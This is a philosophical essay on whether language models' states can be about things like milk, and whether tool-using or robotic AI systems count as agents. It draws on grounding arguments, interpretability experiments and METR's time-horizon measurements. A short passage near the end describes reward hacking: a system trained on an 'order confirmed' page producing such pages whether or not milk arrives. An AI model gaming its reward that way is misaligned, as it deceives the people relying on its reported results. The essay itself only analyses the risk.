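Suppose Ana asks a language model whether she can still drink milk that she left out overnight, and the model produces a warning to throw it away. The warning is about milk because she and other English speakers read it that way. It is harder to say whether anything inside the model is about milk itself or only about the word "milk".

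### The argument from passivity

Prinz and Clark wrote long before there were language models of this kind, but their view suggests a simple argument:

1. A state is about something in the world only if it helps to guide action on that thing, or is built out of states that guide action on other things.
2. No state of a text-only model helps to guide action on anything except text.
3. So no state of a text-only model is about anything except text.

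Clark later wrote a fuller version with Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek and Friston. *Generating Meaning* (2024) compares living things with what it calls passive AI. It argues, roughly, that organisms and language models both learn to predict what comes next, but an organism needs its predictions to stay alive, so it has to predict what it will sense if it does one thing or another. It tests those predictions whenever it acts. This anchors what it has learned to its body and surroundings, which the paper considers essential for developing genuine understanding. A system that learns from finished data can't intervene in the world, so it lacks this anchor. *Predictive Minds* (2023), which treats language models as atypical active inference agents, reports the same contrast.

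Surprisal, which is higher for less probable events, illustrates the difference. Suppose a language model gives "fridge" a probability of 20% after the words "Ana keeps the milk in the". When "fridge" comes next, the surprisal is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 60%, the surprisal falls to 0.51. When Ana's carton felt unexpectedly light, she could also swap it for a full one, but a network in the first stage of training can't make a different word come next.

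Some things are harder to learn without being able to intervene. Someone who only watches a barometer will notice that rain tends to follow when the needle drops, but pushing the needle down and finding that no rain comes would teach them that the needle doesn't cause it. A language model can't push the needle, but it can learn what happens from people who have written about it, as most of us did. This is an argument about how minds learn, like claim (b), that a child must act in order to learn to think. Concluding that a passive model's states aren't about rain at all still requires the first premise.

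In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) define passive training as training on data that someone else has selected. They point out that AI systems built on language models learn in the opposite order from people. A child learns how cups behave before learning to talk about them, whereas these systems start with language. Someone who asks for a cup and adds that it is fragile relies on the listener to know how to hold it and how its owner would feel if it broke.

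Some of the neuroscience they describe fits the argument less well. Grid cells, which help animals keep track of where they are, can show organised activity before an animal has any experience of navigating. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that much of this structure is there from the start, and that movement then calibrates it. But calibration is a cause whose effects can last after it stops, as when a watch keeps the right time after its owner has stopped adjusting it.

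They also discuss *C. elegans*, a worm with fewer than 400 neurons. Researchers held a worm still and recorded 109 of its neurons, whose activity passed through patterns that correspond to crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues say the worm has a minimal grounded model, but one that mainly represents the worm's own movements rather than the richer structure of the outside world. So even on their account, a model can be grounded in action without representing much of the outside world.

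### A dictionary, an octopus and a recording of everything

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem in 1990, when most AI systems worked by applying rules to symbols. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese could look up one string of characters after another and never find out what any of them stood for. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. *Can Large Language Models Think?* (Chalmers, 2023) quotes a passage in which Harnad says that a system needs sensorimotor capacities, including the capacity to interact with the world on its own.

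In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two castaways on neighbouring islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus listens in, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult.

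*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that language models often give plausible answers to questions like that. It therefore changes the story so that the castaways may never notice. This is fairer to the octopus, but it also means we can't tell from the quality of its messages whether they are about coconuts.

These authors differ on what is missing. Bender and Koller stressed that a system trained only on text has no access to what speakers intend to communicate. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, whom Chalmers quotes, wrote in 2023 that word meaning in people and machines "must be grounded in perception and action". Only Harnad's account and Lake and Murphy's clearly include action.

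A thought experiment from Coelho Mollo and Millière helps separate action from information about action. In it, millions of people receive a brain implant at birth that records everything they sense and every movement they make. Engineers train a network on the recordings, and it learns to predict the next few seconds of a person's recording from the seconds before. The network has all this sensory and motor information, but it has never moved anything, and its training is as passive as a language model's.

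If the argument from passivity is right, nothing in this network is about milk, even though it can predict exactly how a carton will feel in someone's hand. Clark and his co-authors could accept that, but others will find it hard to believe. Those who do can't object to language models just because the models are trained passively. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text contains much less information about the world than such recordings would, but that the difference is one of degree.

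### Can a chain of words reach the milk?

Chalmers's pure thinkers, which have never sensed anything, were meant to show that thought doesn't require senses. A language model differs from them because it takes in and produces text, so he also imagines a *pure thinker/talker*, which can understand and produce language but has no other senses. If someone tells it that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, Chalmers thinks it could start to think about Obama, much as we come to think about people we have only read about. If Ana tells it that this carton smells odd, it could think about that carton by relying on her reference to it.

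In *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, from a debate in March 2023, Chalmers (2023) concluded that language models don't need sensory grounding for thinking and understanding in general. They arguably do need it to fully grasp colours and bodily skills, as would any thinker without senses. But his argument depends on the assumption that the content of thought doesn't come from guiding action.

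His remarks about Obama suggest a different reply, which Fodor's causal theory might support. Cows cause farmers to think about cows, farmers write "cow", and the written word then causes a state in the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with the way most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because others have told them about it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly suggests that if a model's states refer to things, they do so because people's use of words to refer to things has left traces in the relations between words, and training has turned those traces into stable relations between numbers.

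But Fodor required more than a causal chain. He asked which of a symbol's causes it would still respond to if we broke the others. We can try this with the model's state for milk:

- Suppose the word "milk" no longer sets off the state. Then milk can't set it off either (if we ignore other words for it), because it only ever did so through the word.
- Suppose people stop drinking milk and there is none left, so milk no longer causes anyone to write about it. The word "milk" in an old recipe would still set off the state.

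So the state's connection with milk depends on its connection with the word, and not the other way round, which means that the state is about the word by Fodor's test.

Evidence from several languages may support the view that these models think about the world. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined what happened inside a model asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity was the same in all three cases. A state that responds to "milk", "lait" and "leche" isn't tied to any one word, and the obvious thing the words have in common is that people use them for milk. A critic could answer that all three also appear near words for cows, cheese and fridges, so the state might be about a pattern in text that runs across languages.

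The same test gives a doubtful result for people. Ana has only read about uranium, so her concept would also be about the word "uranium". Fodor could say that she intends to talk about whatever experts use the word for, but it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that one expression can have many meanings, that only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can settle which it has, and that language models lack the required attitudes. It argues that they lack them because they learn only from text and so have no information about the things their words would refer to. The argument from intentions therefore relies on the same claim about text that it was supposed to support.

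### What does training select for?

Coelho Mollo and Millière have a better answer to the problem about words, because they don't rely on causal chains alone. They ask what training gives a model's states the function of doing. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), states two conditions, which they take from teleosemantics:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
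2. A process of selection has given the state the function of carrying that information.

Predicting the next token doesn't obviously meet the second condition, since whether a prediction is right depends only on which token comes next. The second stage of training, in which people rank answers, looks more promising because they are usually told to prefer truthful ones. An answer that milk keeps for a month on a windowsill should score badly because milk spoils much sooner than that. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that states which help to produce true answers persist through this training *because* they carry information about the world. If so, the model has misrepresented something when its answer is false, even if nobody notices.

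Raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If most of them believe the myth that a goldfish forgets everything after three seconds, training will reinforce it. We could say that the function of the model's states is to track facts about goldfish and that the training failed, or that their function is to track what raters will approve of and that the training worked. Millikan and Neander disagree in much the same way about the frog that snaps at pellets.

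Training with automatic checks avoids this problem, because a program can test whether a number is prime or whether some code runs without relying on raters' opinions. But a program can't check the milk, and primes and code are the easiest cases for a text-only model because the number or the code itself can be in its text.

In a comment on the same post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that engineers also adjust an ordinary controller, such as one that keeps an oven at the right temperature, so that its internal states guide successful behaviour, and he asked what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that simple devices have states with simple contents, because they are careful not to claim that content is enough for a mind or for understanding. That makes their conclusion easier to believe, but it leaves open whether language models think. They also suggest that the contents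 of a model's states may be alien. Training might select a state because it tracks something that helps with prediction but matches no human concept, so a state we label "milk" could be about something slightly different.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, replies that the problem remains unsolved because only organisms achieve grounding, through encounters with a world that matters to them. On this view, language coordinates with that connection to the world but can't create it. The view resembles enactivism and has the same trouble explaining how a creature to which milk matters comes to have states that are true or false about milk.

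### Boards, capitals and taxi rides

Chalmers gives a reason to expect language models to learn about more than text. A network trained on a huge collection of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall, might memorise them, but it would predict new answers better with something like a map of the system. He concludes that training a network hard enough on prediction could produce internal models of the world, just as natural selection for fitness produced abilities distinct from fitness.

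Experiments with the board game Othello support this. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training, it chose an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained a second, smaller network to identify whether each square was empty, black or white from the first network's internal activity. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time when the activity came from an untrained network. When the researchers changed the first network's activity to match a different position, its predicted moves changed to suit that position.

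In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

Lindsey and colleagues used a similar method on facts about the world. They gave a model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". Inside the model they found activity associated with Texas, although the sentence didn't mention Texas. When they replaced this activity with activity associated with California, the model produced "Sacramento". So the model seems to have worked out the state first and then used it to find the capital.

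Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York, which is close to Chalmers's subway example. The networks gave valid directions nearly all the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map the directions implied, it contained streets that couldn't exist. A small number of detours reduced one network's success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

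Vafa and other colleagues followed this up in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the paths of planets, and it predicted new paths very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but not for the forces behind them.

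Such experiments don't show whether language models in general have models of the world, because the answer seems to vary with the subject and the training. A match between a network's activity and the world also doesn't give that activity content. You can match seven mugs on a shelf with the days of the week, but the mugs aren't about the days. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this point about the earlier evidence on colour and space. That evidence includes a language model that had seen colour codes for a few words and could produce roughly the right codes for others, so its states seem to be arranged somewhat as colours are.

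In the Othello and Dallas experiments, changing the model's internal state also changed its output in the way one would expect if the state represented the board or the region. The models therefore meet Shea's requirement that a system actually use the correspondence, whereas mugs on a shelf do not.

Othello may also be a special case. People can play it by calling out moves, so a list of moves contains everything that matters in the game, whereas a list of sentences about milk leaves out the milk itself, including its taste and weight. The Dallas experiment is more useful, because Texas is a real place. But someone who thinks the model's state is only about how the words "Texas" and "Austin" go together in text will predict the same result from altering that state as someone who thinks it is about the place.

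### Is producing text a way of acting?

According to the argument from passivity, a text-only model guides action only on text. But Ana counts as acting on the milk if she gets somebody else to fetch it, and the paralysed man who spelled out his order for goulash soup was acting too. If Ana reads the model's warning and pours the milk down the sink, the model has affected the milk through her. The octopus affects the castaways in the same way when they follow its advice about coconuts.

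A text-only language model is not a pure reflector, which by definition thinks but never affects its surroundings. The model does affect its surroundings, and it may not think.

Having an effect isn't enough to make something an action. A misprinted label can also make Ana pour away good milk, but the label hasn't acted. The man who ordered soup wanted soup, and would have tried again if someone had brought him porridge. A language model in a conversation can do something that looks similar. If Ana types that the carton is unopened and doesn't need refrigeration, the next answer will probably change. But if she drinks the milk without replying, the result never reaches the model. *Predictive Minds* concludes that language models lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects, but otherwise fit the active inference framework fairly well.

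The second stage of training includes a kind of feedback loop, because graders score the model's answers and the scores change the network, though nobody has to pour any milk. Whether this training can give the network an internal state that is about milk depends on whether the scores track facts about milk or the graders' preferences.

Hutto and Myin are radical enactivists, but their theory leaves more room than one might expect for language models to have thoughts about the world, because it ties content to making claims and accepting correction, not to skill with objects. A chatbot makes claims and changes them when people object, though it lacks the animal skills that Hutto and Myin think come first. They could say that it only imitates the practice, but they would then have to explain what else a participant needs. If the answer is a living body with interests of its own, their account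 no longer explains content by conversation alone.

### Treating a model as if it had beliefs

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to avoid much of this in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We can predict what a chess computer will do by studying its circuits or program, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. He thought that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour in this way, there is no deeper fact about whether it really has beliefs. Ana can predict the model's answer by supposing it believes that warm milk goes off, so on this view we may say that it believes this.

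Chalmers came close to this attitude about understanding, though not about consciousness. He distinguished behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding, and said that current models may do the first but not the second. When he asked himself whether they *really* understand, he answered "mu", a word used in Zen Buddhism to reject a question.

Fodor would have objected that beliefs must exist before anyone interprets them, because he took them to be causes. Dennett had a partial answer, since a pattern in a system's behaviour can exist without anyone noticing it. A more practical objection is that the stance may give the wrong predictions. If we treated Vafa's network as if it knew the streets of New York, our predictions would be right until there was a detour, which a taxi driver who knew the streets would go round.

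Language models can also play parts. If Ana asks a model to answer as a man who believes that milk never goes off, it will. To predict its output, she has to treat it as if it had the man's beliefs for a few sentences and different beliefs after that. An actor can play the same part, but he also has to decide whether to drink the milk in his own fridge, and what he does gives us a reason to say which beliefs are his.

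The stance also requires us to attribute desires, because we can't predict what a system will do from its beliefs alone. We could suppose that a text-only model wants to tell the truth, to please the people who rate its answers, or to continue the text as a person would. These assumptions nearly always predict the same answer about milk, but they predict different answers about goldfish.

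## Does acting through software or robots make an artificial system an agent?

Ana can ask a language model whether her milk is still safe, and she can now also ask it to buy more. Many models can run code, search the web and operate a computer, so they can affect things without a person reading their output and acting on it. Companies call these systems agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and says that AI developers increasingly draw on it. But a washing machine also acts upon the world in some sense, so we need to know what makes an effect the system's own action.

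### Ordering milk

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, combines a model with a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them. If Ana asks a system like this for two litres of milk by Saturday, it might go through these steps:

1. The scaffold gives the model her request and a picture of a supermarket's web page.
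2. The model produces a short text that names an action, such as clicking the button next to a carton.
3. The scaffold carries out the click.
4. The scaffold gives the model a picture of the basket, which turns out to contain oat drink. The model produces an instruction to remove it, and the loop continues until the order goes through.

Long tasks depend on checking for mistakes and correcting them. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out in *Transforming Agency* that a system could follow a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still leave eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it has a 36% chance of completing 50 steps without one. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with none left uncorrected rises to about 60%.

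Some robots use a similar loop. A *vision-language-action* model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the milk in the fridge", and produces arm movements instead of clicks. New images arrive as the arm moves, so the robot can adjust its next movement if the carton slips. Barandiaran and Almendros thought it was too early to judge how well such robots would work.

METR has measured how difficult a task these systems can complete when they act through software. It times human experts on a set of tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people need. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, compared with about five hours for the version released two and a half months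 earlier. These figures are the time human experts need, and such systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

The figures are also rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Most of these tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

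Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse when a task required judgment. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks a system can complete.

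Even a perfect measurement of this kind would show how capable a system is, but not whether it is an agent. Nobody thinks pocket calculators do arithmetic on purpose, though they have been better at it than people for decades.

### An individual with norms of its own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, begin with a rough description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from it:

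- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, so its boundary doesn't depend on an observer.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is a source of activity, and doesn't only undergo what outside forces do to it.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this activity by norms of its own.

A bacterium meets all three conditions, because it maintains its own boundary and swims towards the sugar it needs for that. A desk, a lamp and a pen, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. An agent can meet the second condition without supplying all the energy for what it does. A gliding bird, for example, lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements of its wings.

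Robots usually fail the first condition. Bolts hold a robot's parts together, but its designer decides what it is for and what counts as working properly. Barandiaran and his co-authors argue that an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer, because the observer is an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end. I think this shows only that *some* agents must define themselves. Others might have boundaries set by those agents. A company, for example, can sign a contract, although people decide what belongs to it.

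Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions to language models and concluded that the models are not autonomous agents. Some of their reasons have held up better than others now that models have tools, memory and training on tasks.

One reason Barandiaran and Almendros gave was that a model only reacts. It does nothing until it receives a prompt, and then it rolls downhill, as they put it, towards the next output. This is less true of the shopping system, because after Ana's one request, most of what the model takes in results from its own earlier output. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such extensions let a model partly escape its reactive nature. The system still needs her request to get started, but her brother might also need to be asked before he goes to the shop. He would still be the one who goes, though unlike the system, he also does things nobody asked for.

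Barandiaran and Almendros also said that a model has no internal memory, and compared it to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. A scaffold can keep notes for a model, but Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object that systems with external memory and tools are still stateless. Leonard's notes are outside his head too, though, and Barandiaran and Almendros describe him as using them to regain his agency. So a lack of internal memory is, on its own, a weak reason to deny that a system is an agent.

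Another of their reasons was that a model never recognises a mistake unless something prompts it to. In the shopping loop, the picture of the basket prompts it, much as seeing the basket would prompt Ana.

Their point about norms is harder to answer, because people still choose what training rewards, even when it rewards finishing tasks. Their point about individuality also mostly survives. They said that a model isn't the product of its own activity and isn't even directly affected by it. The second claim no longer holds during reinforcement learning (training by reward), in which the results of a model's output change the network. But engineers usually leave the network fixed afterwards, and a system can be changed by its activity without sustaining itself through it. It is also unclear whether the agent would be the network, which may be serving thousands of other shoppers at the same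 moment, or the network together with the scaffold and Ana's notes.

### Learning from results

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, asks how a system came to produce its outputs and sets aside whether it maintains itself. He compares two neural networks. AlexNet labels pictures. During training, it labels a picture, receives the right answer, and then gets another picture, which doesn't depend on its label. DQN plays Atari video games. It receives only the screen and the score, never the right move, and its moves affect what it receives next. It therefore has to learn moves that bring no points now but make points possible later. Butlin calls this learning sensitive to *instrumental value*. He thinks that something is an agent if and only if it learned to produce its outputs in this way, so he counts DQN as an agent but not AlexNet.

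DQN keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the reward it has just received, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a shopping system learned like this, with γ at 0.9, all its estimates starting at zero, and a reward of 10 for paying for the right milk. The first time it pays, the error is 10, so its estimate for paying rises. Suppose it rises to 10. The next time the system searches for milk, it gets no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9, so its estimate for searching rises because searching leads to paying.

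By Butlin's standard, a model trained only to predict text isn't an agent, because its outputs in training don't affect what it receives next. A model rewarded for completing multi-step tasks probably is. Engineers usually train language models with other methods, which score a whole attempt and make the steps of better attempts more likely. But Butlin also accepts a method that credits each action with the total reward that followed it. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada likewise treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems, and asks whether such an agent could deserve blame.

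Butlin's account makes agency depend on history. A system that has stopped learning is still an agent if it learned in the right way, but a system trained to imitate its behaviour isn't. Such imitators could easily arise, because engineers often train small models on the output of large ones. Two shopping systems might produce the same plan and put the same milk in the basket, but on this account only one of them would be acting. Butlin accepts a similar result for Swampman, a duplicate of a person created by chance, who he thinks wouldn't be an agent at first.

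### Agency by degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that any single property can do all the work we want from the idea of agency. On his account, systems vary along five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: supposing that the system aims for certain states helps us to predict, understand or control it.
- *Autonomy*: it can start doing things by itself and, at higher levels, relies on what it has learned.
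- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning*: it has learned to do one thing for the sake of another, perhaps over a long time.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons. (Dung is using the word for something other than aboutness.) Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons is enough for this, though it may not be the only way.

An ordinary chatbot waits for a prompt and only gives people text, so it lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy. The shopping system has more efficacy, though not much if Ana watches and corrects it. A robot that puts the milk away unaided has a lot. Reward-based training would give either of them some ability to plan. It is less clear whether they act for reasons. A model can generate a good reason for removing the oat drink, but that reason may not explain why the system removed it.

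Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy. The paralysed man who ordered goulash soup would then have less efficacy than a program that orders milk. Dung doesn't have to say that the man is less of an agent overall, because on his account one being has more agency than another only if it scores higher on at least one dimension and lower on none. But efficacy still seems to measure something other than the ability to act, since a king whose servants fetch everything for him would also score low.

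Dispositional accounts of belief and desire require even less than Dung does. If wanting milk is just being disposed to do what should get it, given one's beliefs, the shopping system seems to want milk until the order goes through. It removes the oat drink, and it tries another supermarket if the first has run out. A text-only model gave us much less behaviour of this kind to judge by. Perrier and Bennett warn that people too readily assume that such systems can sustain coherent goals and adapt to new contexts. If a slight change in the wording of a web page led the system to buy paint, we would have to withdraw the claim that it wants milk or limit the claim to ordinary pages. This is a fair test, and a dispositional theorist can accept either result.

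*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if it took one action or another. A system that compares two delivery times before choosing one arguably does this.

| Criterion | Model trained only to predict text | Shopping system rewarded for completing tasks | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
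| A self-distinguishing individual with its own norms | No | No | Yes |
| Learning from the results of its own outputs | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Dung's five dimensions | Minimal goal-directedness | Some agency on most of them | Some on the first three |
| Models of what would happen | Doubtful | Arguably | Probably not |
| The right patterns of behaviour | Few | Yes, during the task | Simple ones |

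Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and say that determining whether a system has it is notoriously difficult. Borderline cases don't seem to be the only reason, since the bacterium in the table is the clearest example of an agent on one criterion but probably fails others that the shopping system meets.

### Does acting change what the system's states are about?

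Suppose that on Monday morning engineers connect a text-only model to a supermarket's website, without training it any further, and that in the afternoon it orders Ana's milk. The main theories of content give different answers about whether its state for milk has changed:

- On Fodor's causal theory, being able to order milk changes nothing. A camera might, because milk could then set off the state without the word "milk".
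- On success semantics, the state may have changed at once, because it now guides purchases that succeed only if the carton contains milk.
- On teleosemantics, it hasn't changed yet, because no process has selected the state for its effect on purchases. Further training on the results could change it.

The cursor example seemed to support something like the third answer, since the brain signal's meaning changed with practice, not when someone connected the wires. But a lot depends on which results the engineers base the reward on. If the reward depends on a page that says "order confirmed", training will favour whatever produces such pages, whether or not any milk arrives. METR has to check its own tests for *reward hacks*, in which a system scores well without doing the task as intended.

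A robot that puts milk in a fridge has closer contact with milk. If its reward depended on a sensor that weighed the shelf, nobody's opinion about milk would affect the reward, but a carton of juice could earn the same reward. Training on results avoids the myths that human raters may believe, but the results always have to be measured, and the system's states may come to track the measurement instead of the milk. People face a milder version of this problem, as the woman who was happy with imitation cherries did.

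Suppose the robot's training has gone well, and engineers run a second copy of its network. The copy receives the same images and sensor readings as the original, but its outputs go nowhere, so it resembles the kitten in the basket. If the original has a state about the milk in its gripper, it is hard to deny that the copy has one too. Prinz and Clark could accept this, because the copy would move an arm if someone connected one, so its disposition to act is only blocked. They could also say that the state has its content in both networks because of training in which the original acted. The copy therefore shows at most that a state can keep its content after action stops, not whether a network that had never controlled anything could have had such a state.

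### A body, or any closed loop?

The robot must handle weight, friction and slipping cartons, while the shopping system doesn't. The robot therefore gets information that a website can't provide, but a recording could give much of it to a network that never moved. Butlin's conditions for agency don't include any further role a body might play, and DQN counts as an agent under them although its whole world is a video game. Dung rates the efficacy of such systems as low because their environment is virtual.

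Butlin doesn't think a closed loop is enough for agency either. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it has warmed up, and he sees no appeal in calling it an agent. He thinks an agent must also learn which outputs lead to good results later.

For an enactivist, the robot is hardly closer to being an agent than the shopping system is, because although it has a body, nothing it does keeps that body in existence. Enactivists don't require an agent to have limbs, or even to be alive. Barandiaran and his co-authors say that the kind of organisation they describe isn't limited to living organisms, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that their conditions don't mention being alive. She argues that the enactivist notion of agency, unlike one based on intentions, can apply to groups and to systems made up of people and machines. Perhaps Ana and her shopping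 system together could be an agent even if the system alone isn't.

### If the milk never arrives

Enactivists think the shopping system isn't an agent because nothing happens to it if the order fails. Ana is the one who drinks her coffee black and is annoyed. A bacterium, by contrast, dies if it finds no sugar for long enough. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model is never at risk and has no concern for whether it achieves a goal. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) connects agency with autonomous systems that, like a living cell, are far from equilibrium and must keep remaking themselves.

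Engineers could train a robot to return to its charger before its battery runs out. But a robot with a flat battery can be recharged, whereas a starved bacterium can't be revived. Even if the engineers built a robot that broke down for good when its battery ran out, its norms would still come from them. An enactivist would want the robot to make and repair its own parts, so that its needs came from what it was. If someone built a robot like that, I don't see how an enactivist could refuse to call it an agent.

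The functionalist reply is that much of what matters to animals has little to do with staying alive. Pacific salmon swim up rivers to spawn and then die. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk he gave in 2026, uses reproduction in an argument about experiences that feel good or bad:

1. Animals have such experiences in connection with external events, such as reproduction.
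2. A system that isn't alive could replicate the internal processes behind these experiences.
3. Whether a system has a conscious experience depends on its internal features.

If all three are true, a machine can't be ruled out just because it isn't alive and doesn't maintain itself. Enactivists will probably reject the third, since many think experience depends on a whole organism and its interactions with its surroundings.

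Enactivists also have an answer to the salmon example. Barandiaran and Almendros allow norms to come from habits rather than metabolism. A philosopher struggling to write a good paper, for example, is maintaining an identity as a philosopher, which they could give up and still survive. But enactivists then have to explain why a machine couldn't have habits that matter to it in the same way. One difference is that a person's habits get stronger with use and fade without it, while a network that engineers have stopped training is the same after a million orders as after one. A system that kept learning from its own choices would be a harder case.

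We can't settle whether an artificial system is an agent by saying that reward makes success good for it. Butlin points out that in one common kind of training, the reward changes the network only after the network has processed the input. So nothing in that processing resembles being pleased with the result. He thinks AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a better candidate because it evaluates possible positions during play, and its evaluations affect which moves it makes.

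Even if nothing is at stake for a machine, its states might still be true or false. A heart can fail to do its job although nothing matters to the heart, and on Butlin's account of agency, a system's goals set standards of success whether or not the system cares about meeting them. An enactivist who thinks the machine's states can't be about milk therefore needs a further argument that a state can be false only if things matter to its owner. A particular false belief needn't matter to the person who holds it, since Ana could be wrong about what sea cows ate and never be worse off.
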